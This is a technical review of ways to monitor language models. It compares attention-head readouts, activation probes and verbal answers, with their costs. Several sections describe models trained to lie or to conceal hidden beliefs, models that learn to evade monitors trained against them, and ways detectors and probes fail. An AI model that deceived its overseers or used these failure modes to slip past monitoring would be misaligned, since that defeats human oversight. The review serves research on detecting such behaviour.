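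The two sycophancy studies seem to disagree about how closely sycophancy and truth are related. Genadi and colleagues found that only 32% of their top heads were also among the top heads for truthfulness, and that the two sets of probe directions pointed slightly away from each other. They chose heads by probe accuracy and studied users who object to an answer, whereas Pandey chose heads by the size of their outputs and studied users who state a belief. Pandey also argues that two tasks can use the same heads but different directions. For example, his test of agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same heads, but their outputs pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

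### The right place and the wrong answer

As in the tests on long chat histories, a model can attend to the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) compares attention with image regions that people marked as evidence for a question. The deeper layers of vision-language models attended much more to those regions than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports almost the same pattern for models that read text from images.

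Attention to answer options follows a different pattern from attention to evidence. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, models attended much more to the correct option than to the others when they answered correctly. When they answered incorrectly, their attention to the option they chose was statistically indistinguishable from their attention to the correct one. An even split like this could be a sign that the model is unsure, but it wouldn't show which option is correct.

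Sometimes attention doesn't separate success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models use a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could obscure a few heads that did respond to the instruction.

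### A dilemma in choosing heads

A monitor can use heads that drive the model's answer or heads that disagree with it, and both choices have drawbacks. Heads that drive the answer are likely to share its errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that disabling a few heads in their judges removed 33% to 54% of the bias towards answers in a certain position, so reading the attention of those heads would reproduce the bias. The filter heads are also at risk of sharing the model's errors because the model depends on them to pick an item. A user's hint that changes the model's pick may do so by changing where these heads attend.

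When attention heads disagree with the model's answer, the heads can be more accurate. Select-and-copy heads were more accurate than the model's answers on several multiple-choice benchmarks. But their extra accuracy may not come from a judgment that the model acts on.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 passages and gets 100 wrong. If attention heads chosen for their influence on its answer agree with that answer on 980 passages, they can correct at most 20 of the errors. Heads chosen for their accuracy might correct 60. Those corrections would be useful for checking facts, but they would not show that the model had internally reached the right judgment.

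There may be a way out if a head normally contributes to the answer and a later part of the model overrides it under pressure. Pandey's results on Gemma-2-2B fit this picture. A test for an attention readout would need three steps:

1. In a neutral conversation, move the heads' queries and check that the answer follows.
2. Add pressure from the user, and find cases where the heads still attend to the false sentence but the model no longer names it.
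3. Disable the later components that respond to the pressure, and check that the answer returns to the sentence the heads attend to.

Attention heads that passed all three steps would encode a judgment that affects the model's output when nothing interferes. Published experiments cover parts of these steps, but apparently none covers all three using the model's attention to false statements.

A disagreement can also arise without the model hiding anything, because the monitor's question may trigger a selection that the model didn't make when it wrote its reply. The monitor should let the model answer the added question too. If the written answer now agrees with the attention, the question alone was enough to get the model's judgment. Asking would probably catch many of the uncorrected claims in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, since the models corrected most of them when each was the only thing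 in the prompt.

### Why a head attended where it did

The dilemma would be easier to manage if a monitor could tell what made a head attend to a sentence. Researchers at Anthropic developed a method for this, QK attributions, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few recognisable features. If the query token's hidden state is $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and the key token's is $\sum_j b_j v_j$, the attention score before softmax is, up to scaling,

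$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the researchers can list the pairs that raised or lowered the score.

In the invented example below, two heads give the same sentence the same score for different reasons.

| Feature at the question | Feature at the sentence | Head A | Head B |
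|---|---|---|---|
| Request for false statements | Conflict with a known fact | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Request for false statements | Unexpected name | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| User has expressed doubt | Statement the user questioned | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| All other pairs | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The attention weights alone couldn't distinguish these heads, but the attributions show that a monitor should trust only head A.

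Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads that selected the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Suppressing the feature on 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. This result is encouraging for attention readouts because these heads responded to something like a judgment of correctness.

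When asked whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red, the model used two groups of attention heads. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads" did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries moved the attention and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Both groups attend to the same word, so the sign of a false statement is which group attends to it. Pooling the groups would show attention on "banana" in either case and hide the difference.

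The method has limits that matter for monitoring. It explains a token's raw attention score but does not automatically explain why that token received more attention than the others. Errors in the approximation also prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had computed the "correct answer" feature. Because people assign the feature names, a feature labelled "correct answer" might actually represent the answer the model intends to give, which would make it useless for catching a lie. Testing the feature on conversations where the model knowingly gives a wrong answer would help to distinguish these meanings.

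### Models that lie

No published study appears to have examined where a lying model attends after an evaluative question. The closest work, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and uses hidden states. Cooney and colleagues first had to find models that lie, meaning that they believe the opposite of what they write. They reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence of such beliefs. A model trained to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it, or may produce it without any belief at all.

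They therefore trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked about the user's gender, its answer is that it has no information. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the model's hidden states after a follow-up question about its answer, and the probe's training examples include that question. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

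| Detector | Balanced accuracy on the trained liars |
|---|---|
| Two earlier methods, one using hidden states and one using answer probabilities | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The detectors that don't read the reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original Qwen models were prompted to lie. A detector's success on prompted lies is therefore a poor guide to its success on lies that come from training. The reasoning monitor leads partly because Cooney and colleagues, when choosing their models, kept only beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

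A lying model can lie again when asked a follow-up question, and an attention readout has the same weakness. If the heads help produce whatever answer the model is about to give, they will attend to the sentence it is going to call false and pass over the one it is lying about.

This would be easy to check with the 13 models. For the model with a hidden belief about the user's gender, a passage could include the sentences "The assistant has no belief about the user's gender" and "The assistant has no belief about the user's hair colour", followed by a question about which statements are false. The first is false and the second is true, though the model would presumably answer that both are true. A readout that detects the lie should pick out only the first.

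## How the readouts hold up under training pressure and changed inputs

Cooney and colleagues studied models trained specifically to lie, but ordinary training can also disrupt a monitor. When developers train a model only on its answers, its attention may change as a side effect. If they include the monitor's score in the reward, training acts directly on the readout. Even without retraining, the inputs will include texts and questions unlike those the monitor's designers tried. A readout that holds up under one of these conditions may fail under another.

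### The argument from necessity

The best reason to expect attention to hold up under training pressure is that the model uses it to produce answers. Without its filter heads, Llama-70B could no longer reliably name a matching item. If the model uses the same heads to pick out false sentences, training that turned their attention away from those sentences would also stop the model from naming them, so any reward for correct answers would discourage this change. This argument gives less reason to expect a probe to hold up, since it may read a direction in the hidden states that the model doesn't use.

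This argument gives less assurance than it seems to, though, because it ties the heads' attention to the model's answer. If training changes the answer, the attention can change too. Ablation also measures only how much a finished model currently relies on the heads. Over thousands of training steps, a model could come to rely on something else.

### How a judgment could leave attention

One known candidate for that something else is marking items in advance. When the question comes before a list, models mark the matching items as they read and hardly use the filter heads. In an attention readout the question comes last, so a model can't mark the fruit in advance unless it predicts a question about fruit. But truth and harm are useful to register in almost any text, so the objection from redundancy is stronger for the judgments a safety monitor needs to read than for the object lists in the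 experiments.

Such a mark still has to reach the answer. Other heads might carry it by attending to the marked sentence, and a new search would find them. But later tokens might also pick up the mark, and the last token could then attend to them instead of the marked sentence. The model would still judge the sentence false and say so.

Measurements at several points in one training run could show which account is right, provided the model keeps naming the false sentence correctly throughout. If it stops doing so, it may have lost the judgment altogether.

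| Measurement during training | If the model still needs the heads | If the selection has moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of the original heads | Stays on the sentence the model names | Drifts away from it |
| Moving those heads' queries between prompts | The answer follows | The answer stays the same |
| Disabling those heads | The model can't name the sentence | The model still names it |
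| Blocking the last token's attention to the sentence | The answer fails | The answer survives if later tokens carry the mark |

Searching again for heads at the end of training would settle most of the remaining uncertainty. If the search finds new heads that attend to the false sentence, the monitor only needs updating, but if it finds none, attention no longer shows a judgment that the model still makes. Sharma and colleagues' earlier test for marks, which replaced each item's vectors with vectors for the same word in a neutral text, would not work here. A false sentence is still false in a neutral text, so its replacement vectors would also carry the mark.

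### Training on answers alone

Training on answers changes where a model attends only indirectly, because the training signal has to pass back through the output logits first, as *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) explains for vision-language models. The changes can still be large. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer science questions and searched for the heads that influenced its answers before and after training. Of the original heads, 59.0% were still in the group after supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, and 72.5% were after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

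Even 59.0% is only about 13 percentage points above chance. The original group contained more than half of the model's heads. The group after supervised training contained 46%, so a random group of that size would have included about 46% of the original heads.

Some of the turnover in heads may come from the search rather than the training. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ran two different searches on the same unchanged models. The two groups of heads they found shared only three to five heads, out of 20 in the larger group, although disabling either group did about equal damage. Running one search twice on an unchanged copy of the model would show how much turnover the method alone produces.

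A fall in attention can also mean that the model has stopped using the information. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on recorded agent runs. Over 800 training updates, the models attended less to the words describing the task and more to the agent's latest observation. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, most heads attended less to the task than at the start. Reinforcement learning had the same effect in the one model they tried it on.

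Liu and colleagues point out that later tokens can carry information about the task, so lower attention to the task description doesn't prove that the model ignores it. They therefore replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. As training went on, the models in most settings repeated the recorded action more often. In one example, a model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Attention and behaviour changed together in this experiment, which is evidence against the idea that later tokens made up for the lower attention in this case. But the attention measurement averages over all heads, so it can't show what a small group like the filter heads did.

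*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) helps show which half of the attention score is likely to change. The study compares six base models with the assistants their developers trained from them. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock measures accuracy by $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 to about 0.92.

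When Laubrock applied probes trained on one version of a model to the other version, they lost at most 0.15 on average at the tokens of the text, but 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token of the prompt in the top third of the layers. In two models, Laubrock also swapped hidden states between versions halfway up the network. Swapping the states at the tokens after the text carried over the change in the answers, while swapping those at the tokens of the text itself had almost no effect.

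In an attention readout, the keys come from the text and the query comes from the last token. These results suggest that training on answers would change the queries more than the keys. A query saved before training might then keep working longer than a fresh one, but it would no longer show how the trained model responds to the question. This is an inference, because Laubrock swapped hidden states and did not measure attention. The losses at the last token were also largest in layers above most of the filter heads.

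Training may sometimes change the keys too. Laubrock repeated the experiment with negated statements, such as one saying that an Indian city is not in China. The base version of OLMo 2 judged these badly, and supervised training fixed most of the problem. Copying only the trained model's layer 12 hidden states for the statement into the base model transferred 75% of the improvement, even when the question came after the statement. Training had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement before it reads any question. The filter heads could use that information as a key, or it could affect the judgment without going through them. In another model, Apertus, copying the statement's hidden states didn't help at any layer.

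Probes for harmful requests can still work after heavy retraining. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the original test set changed by at most 0.03.

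Geometry explains why the rotation did so little harm. If a direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe still captures a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, which is 82% at 35 degrees. In the models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, Tsatsos found that the old probes kept 88% to 98%.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the opposite for models still in training. Probes fitted at one point fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs tested. After realignment, the probes could again recover what the model stored. The results may differ because Tsatsos started from finished base models, whose representations had mostly settled. A developer who monitors a model during training needs to recheck probes and lists of selected heads on fresh labelled examples.

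Researchers must search for filter heads again in each newly trained model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers, where most filter heads are, varied most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable.

### When the readout enters the reward

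Developers can also train attention directly, as HeadRank did for search. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) does this with a reward. Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t\, D(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{\text{old}})\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the model's current attention at token $t$, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is its attention during an earlier attempt at the same task, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. $A_t$ is positive if the attempt went well and negative if it went badly. Minimising the loss therefore moves attention towards the patterns of good attempts and away from those of bad ones, without going through the output.

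Training can change where a model attends without making its attention more informative. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) rewarded a vision-language model for attending more to the image. Accuracy improved little or not at all, and fell noticeably on some tasks. The paper suggests that attention to the image doesn't directly show whether the model uses what is there.

The closest case to using a monitor in the training reward is *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small network to score a model's solutions to mathematics problems from its hidden states and attention maps, and added the score to the reward for correct answers. The scorer does use attention, because when they shuffled the attention maps but not the hidden states, its accuracy at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones fell from 79% to 63%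 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 85% to 76% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Adding this score raised the share of problems that the models solved at least once in eight attempts by 2.9 percentage points on average. Han and colleagues retrained the scorer at intervals because the model's attention drifted during training, so a readout that relies on a fixed set of heads may become less reliable as training continues. But their scorer averages attention over all heads in the last few layers, and they did not ask the model an evaluative question. They also aimed to improve solutions and did not test whether a safety monitor keeps working.

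*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against monitors of their hidden states can sometimes come to evade them. No published study appears to have trained a model against an attention readout taken after an evaluative question, so there is no basis yet for ranking attention readouts against probes or verbal answers under this kind of pressure. The argument from necessity is a reason to run the experiment, but it can't replace the result.

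### A detector that recognised the question

A monitor can also fail without any retraining if it passed its tests for the wrong reason. A clear example is the set of network-information detectors in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, from October 2026, which were meant to detect when a model was retrieving a website's address from a record in the prompt. They used the outputs of selected attention heads, not the attention weights. The table below shows how the training and test data combined records and questions. Its last row is a control that was left out of both.

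| Record in the prompt | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | What is the website's IP address? | Flag |
| Yes | What category is the website? | Don't flag |
| Yes | What does "IP" stand for? | Don't flag |
| No | A sum, such as 67 + 14 | Don't flag |
| No | What is the website's IP address? | Don't flag (control) |

In the first four rows, the retrieval question appears only in cases the detector should flag, so a detector that responded only to the question, whatever the record contained, would get every case right. This is how the unfiltered detectors could score perfectly on held-out data and still flag every prompt in the control. Testing on more held-out data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

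Even the detectors with a filtered set of heads, which avoided these false alarms only in the Qwen models, were unreliable on more natural text. The experimenters wrote ten short examples, such as a server log and a support email, and tried them on all five models. The detectors caught all 25 cases of retrieval but also flagged 13 of the 25 cases they should have ignored. Four of the five detectors flagged a question about a flight's gate number.

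The opposite error also occurred when the question asked for a different field in the record, how long other computers may store it. The share of prompts flagged then ranged from 99% in one Qwen model to zero in one Gemma model. Patching showed that the same heads still carried the answer in every model, so the fault lay in the classifier built on them, which had learned too narrow a boundary.

An attention readout that ranks the sentences of one passage is partly protected from the first error, because a response to the question alone raises every sentence's score equally. But a monitor that flags a passage when its total attention is high could still flag every passage, just as the network detectors flagged every question. The matching control is to show the model passages that contain only true statements and then ask which statements are false.

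### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Probes for harm have a similar weakness. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. On those requests the probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On requests from other sources the advantage was sometimes as small as 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of requests that sound harmful but aren't. A probe can therefore work very well after a change of model and still respond partly to how a request sounds.

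A probe's ranking can even reverse when the kind of text changes. Laubrock trained probes to recognise AI-written newspaper articles, then applied them to chat messages. The Gemma 3 probes had a typical AUROC of about 0.37, meaning they tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

Deception has the same problem, because it covers many different behaviours. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with a standard method for training a probe. The model completes simple factual statements while instructed to be either honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model had. The researchers then tested the probe on ten sets of more realistic deception by Gemma 2 9B.

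The standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a lie to 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny known facts. Probes trained on examples from the test set itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the hidden states contained the information, but the standard probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over to every set.

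Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve on it by rewriting the two instructions to describe particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC on ten sets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best matched probe for each set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row overstates what a developer could expect, because it uses the probe that scored best on each set's own labels. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Knowing what kind of deception to expect helps, but it doesn't make the choice of probe obvious. On artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe written for a given kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three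 in only eight.

Some errors looked systematic. In one conversation, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it gave a truthful answer about software faults. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty went against the role. An attention readout might make a similar mistake if the question asked which statements are "deceptive". Changing that word to "false" is easier than training a new probe, but nobody appears to have measured how much such wording changes affect the results.

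### Order and wording in verbal answers

Verbal answers need no probe or choice of heads, but they depend heavily on how the prompt presents the options. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, asked four models with up to 8 billion parameters which of two responses was better, then swapped their order and asked again. Between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts changed to the other response on JudgeBench, and between 17% and 38% did on MT-Bench, a different set of comparisons.

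Repeating the prompt in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts for any model. This rules out instability in the software, but identical prompts should give identical answers because the models always chose their most likely next token. A judge can therefore give the same verdict each time a prompt is repeated and still depend heavily on the order.

Asking in both orders requires a second judgment but helps identify unreliable verdicts. The first verdict agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only about half of the others. Shaik and colleagues also trained probes that used the hidden state just before the first verdict to predict whether reversing the order would change it. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85 on JudgeBench and worked about as well on MT-Bench without retraining. A probe could help decide which verdicts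 to check, even if it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

The order of the answer options can matter as much as the order of the texts. In Laubrock's experiments, the base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages AI-written when the two options were in one order and none when they were reversed.

Background information in the prompt also had a large effect. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by $\ln 16 = 2.77$ for every text. In five of the six assistants, the log-odds rose by 3.7 to 10.9. Rewording the statement roughly halved the shift in one of them. If a monitor's prompt mentions that harmful requests are rare, the model might give that too much weight and stop reporting them.

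These changes mostly moved the point at which a model said "AI" and had much less effect on how well it separated the two kinds of text. A monitor that uses answer probabilities can therefore partly correct for this by averaging over both orders and setting its threshold with the exact prompt it will use.

Shuffling the options also lowered the scores of the select-and-copy heads, so reading attention doesn't remove the effect of order. For a passage of independent statements, a monitor could shuffle the sentences and check whether the heads still attend to the same sentence. That check is harder for a story or an argument, where moving a sentence can change its meaning or whether it is true.

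## What each readout costs

Developers can help check an attention readout by asking the opposite question, asking an unrelated one, or shuffling the sentences. Each check requires another run of the model, so whether it is practical to run them on every text depends on the computation involved. A monitor also needs labelled examples and changes to the software that serves the model, which can take more resources than the computation.

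### One text, three readouts

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters reads a text of 10,000 tokens. It has 80 layers, a hidden width of 8,192 and heads of width 128, roughly the shape of Llama-70B. Comparing a query with one key takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 256 operations. Scoring the last token's query against every key in 79 heads therefore takes

$$79 \times 10{,}000 \times 256 \approx 0.2 \text{ billion operations.}$$

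A linear probe on every token, at one layer, takes

$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \approx 0.16 \text{ billion.}$$

The two readouts take about the same small amount of compute, but the attention readout also requires the model to process a question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, which gives 140 billion operations per token here. Each token of the question also attends to the whole text in all 5,120 heads, which adds about 26 billion operations per token. A 12-token question then takes 2.0 trillion operations.

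| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Reading the text, which the model does anyway | 1,530 trillion |
| Linear probe on every token | 0.00016 trillion |
| Appended question, 12 tokens | 2.0 trillion |
| Scoring the last query against the keys in 79 heads | 0.0002 trillion |
| Probability of a one-word verbal answer | Almost nothing beyond the question |
| 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 168 trillion |

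Processing the question accounts for 99.99% of the compute the attention readout adds, and the readout uses about 12,000 times as much compute as the probe. A one-word verbal answer uses nearly the same amount as the attention readout, because the pass that produces the query at the final colon also produces the next-token probabilities. But the attention readout can stop after the last head it uses. If that head is in layer 50 of 80, skipping the remaining 30 layers saves a little over a third of the compute.

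Reading attention saves much more computation when the alternative is a long answer. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens takes 84 times as many operations as processing the question. The difference in waiting time is even larger, because the model can process all 12 tokens of the question at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

Asking many separate questions also takes a lot of compute. If the text has 400 sentences and the monitor asks about each one in a 20-token prompt, the questions take 1,330 trillion operations, almost as much as reading the text. One attention readout scores every sentence. However, the model can output the number of the false sentence in just a few extra tokens, so the readout saves much compute only if the monitor needs all 400 scores.

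Asking the question takes 2.0 trillion operations, which adds 0.13% to the computation needed to read 10,000 tokens and about 6% for a 200-token message. If the monitor has to check a reply while the model is writing it, repeating the question after every 50 tokens increases the number of tokens the model processes by 24%, whereas a probe can score every token as it appears.

### Asking on a side branch

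These figures assume that the model doesn't process the text again to answer the question. It doesn't have to, because a token's keys and values never depend on later tokens. Serving software stores these keys and values in a key–value cache and reuses them for every token that follows.

A monitor can use the same store. It starts a side branch at the end of the text, runs the question there, reads the attention, and discards the branch. The user's conversation then continues from the original store. If the monitor put its question into the main conversation instead, the model would read it before writing its next reply, which might change the behaviour the monitor was trying to check.

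The branch can reuse the stored keys and values only if everything before the question is unchanged. The question therefore has to come last, which is also the order in which the filter heads select. As a result, the checks need very different amounts of compute. Asking the opposite question requires a second branch, which takes another 2.0 trillion operations. Shuffling the sentences changes the text, so the model has to reread at least the part after the first moved sentence, which takes up to 1,530 trillion operations.

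A small separate classifier can't reuse the large model's keys and values, so it must read the whole text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that classifier would have 1.4 billion parameters. It would need about 28 trillion operations to read 10,000 tokens, 14 times as many as asking the large model a question on a side branch. Asking the question takes fewer operations for any text longer than about 600 tokens.

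### Why fast kernels don't return the weights

The attention weights exist only briefly inside the GPU. With 10,000 tokens, each head has about 50 million weights, and all 5,120 heads together have 256 billion, which would take up about 500 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most serving software uses fast attention kernels, GPU programs that avoid storing the weights. These kernels process the text in blocks, keep a running total for the softmax, and return only the weighted sum of the values.

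An attention readout needs only the last token's row of weights from each head. The monitor can recompute these 79 rows from the last token's queries and the stored keys, which takes the 0.2 billion operations counted above. This also produces the raw scores before softmax, which are useful for the no-match problem.

The arithmetic is trivial, but getting the queries and keys out of a running server requires extra code. Large models run on several GPUs, commonly with the attention heads divided among them. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire says it captured the residual stream at a point in each layer where the GPUs' separate results had already been merged, partly to keep the implementation simple. It still had to extend SGLang, an open-source serving program, to move the vectors off the GPU. An attention readout has to collect its vectors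 before that merge, from every GPU that holds one of the chosen heads. Sharma and colleagues avoided this work by running their experiments in research libraries, which make internal vectors easy to reach but aren't designed to serve many users at once.

### How many labels each method needs

Asking the model for a verbal answer requires no labels up front. The search for filter heads used 1,024 examples, which a program can generate from lists of fruit and vehicles. The search also has to train its switches by running the large model forwards and backwards. If each prompt has about 100 tokens, one pass through the examples takes about as much compute as reading a few dozen texts of 10,000 tokens. That is a small amount, but each new model requires a new search.

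Probes can need far more labelled data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on 1.04 million labelled chunks of conversation, 234,000 of them harmful. Accuracy was still rising when they reached the full set. Another language model labelled each chunk by working through a series of policy questions over several calls. The developer therefore still has to do much of the computation that careful verbal judgments require, but only once, before deployment.

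Long prompts also make probes more expensive to train. Kramár and colleagues found that training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. They largely avoided the extra cost by changing the probe's design. A probe trained only on short prompts had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for one trained on long prompts.

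For rare behaviour, it is hard to find any positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or as many as they had. The 1,750 extra negatives for spam emails raised the average AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045, and the 340 extra for dishonest answers raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

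Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using it to multiply the positives by ten or more made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. The results are encouraging for monitoring rare misbehaviour, though spam is an easy concept for a modern model. On text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly lowered the share of spam that the probes caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

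If a developer is already running the model on an appended question, a probe can use that question too. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend combining a prompt about the monitoring task with a probe when there is computation to spare, because the combination needs less labelled data and generalises well. For the same 2.0 trillion operations as an attention readout, a developer could therefore use the verbal answer or a probe trained on the hidden states after the question.

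All three methods need labelled texts for testing and for setting the alarm threshold. Clean texts are usually easy to find, but showing that the false-alarm rate is low takes many of them. In one test by Alfano and colleagues, a language-model classifier flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%.

### Adding a new criterion

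The attention readout is much more convenient than a probe when the developer wants to look for something new. Alfano and colleagues' probe covers one policy on cyber misuse in one model, and they leave it to future work to build probes that users could direct with a prompt. An attention readout needs only a new question, if the same heads respond to it. The heads responded to professions, less to nationalities and hardly at all to rhymes, so each new criterion needs its own test.

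| | Attention readout | Linear probe | Verbal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to build it | About 1,000, generated by a program | Labelled texts for each criterion | None |
| To add a criterion | Write a question and test the heads | Label texts and train | Write a question and test it |
| To check ten criteria separately on the 10,000-token text | 20 trillion operations | 1.6 billion operations | 20 trillion operations |
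| To move to a new model | Search for heads again | Retrain, or at least recheck | Recheck the threshold |
| Access needed | Queries and keys | Hidden states | Replies, or answer probabilities |

In every row, asking the model is at least as convenient as reading its attention. Convenience is therefore a reason to use attention instead of a probe, but not instead of asking the model.

With saved queries, which Sharma and colleagues used to classify everyday objects, the attention readout could take about as little computation as a probe, at 0.2 billion operations for each new text. This would first need testing on false sentences, since a query saved from one passage may not work for another.

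### What developers have measured

Published estimates of how much compute probes save vary widely. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of six orders of magnitude. The savings depend heavily on what the probe is compared with. In the worked example, a question on a side branch takes 12,000 times as much compute as the probe, while a second 70-billion-parameter model that has to read the whole text takes more than nine million times as much.

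Operation counts also understate how much a probe slows a real server. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The probe takes 688,384 operations per token, about 0.0015% as many as Beam itself. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of the four GPUs that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the server held back each token until the probe had scored it.

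Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the output loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower. An attention readout would probably have similar overheads from moving data and waiting for scores, plus the computation needed to process its question.

The probe was also more accurate than much larger monitors on the task it was trained for. It caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model with 104 billion active parameters, when given the policy as a prompt. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

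Developers often combine a monitor that needs little computation with one that needs more. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor runs on real traffic without affecting the replies. A linear probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the whole system used 3.5% of the computation of their previous classifiers. An earlier version of those classifiers had increased computation by 23%. If the previous classifiers added about as much, the new system adds less than 1%.

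Kramár and colleagues used a probe and consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure. This produced a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's internal monitoring also starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work.

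An attention readout would fit best as the second stage of such a system. If a probe forwarded 5.5% of texts to it, asking the question would take an average of 0.11 trillion operations per text instead of 2.0 trillion. A verbal answer would bring the same saving, and neither method could recover a case the probe missed.

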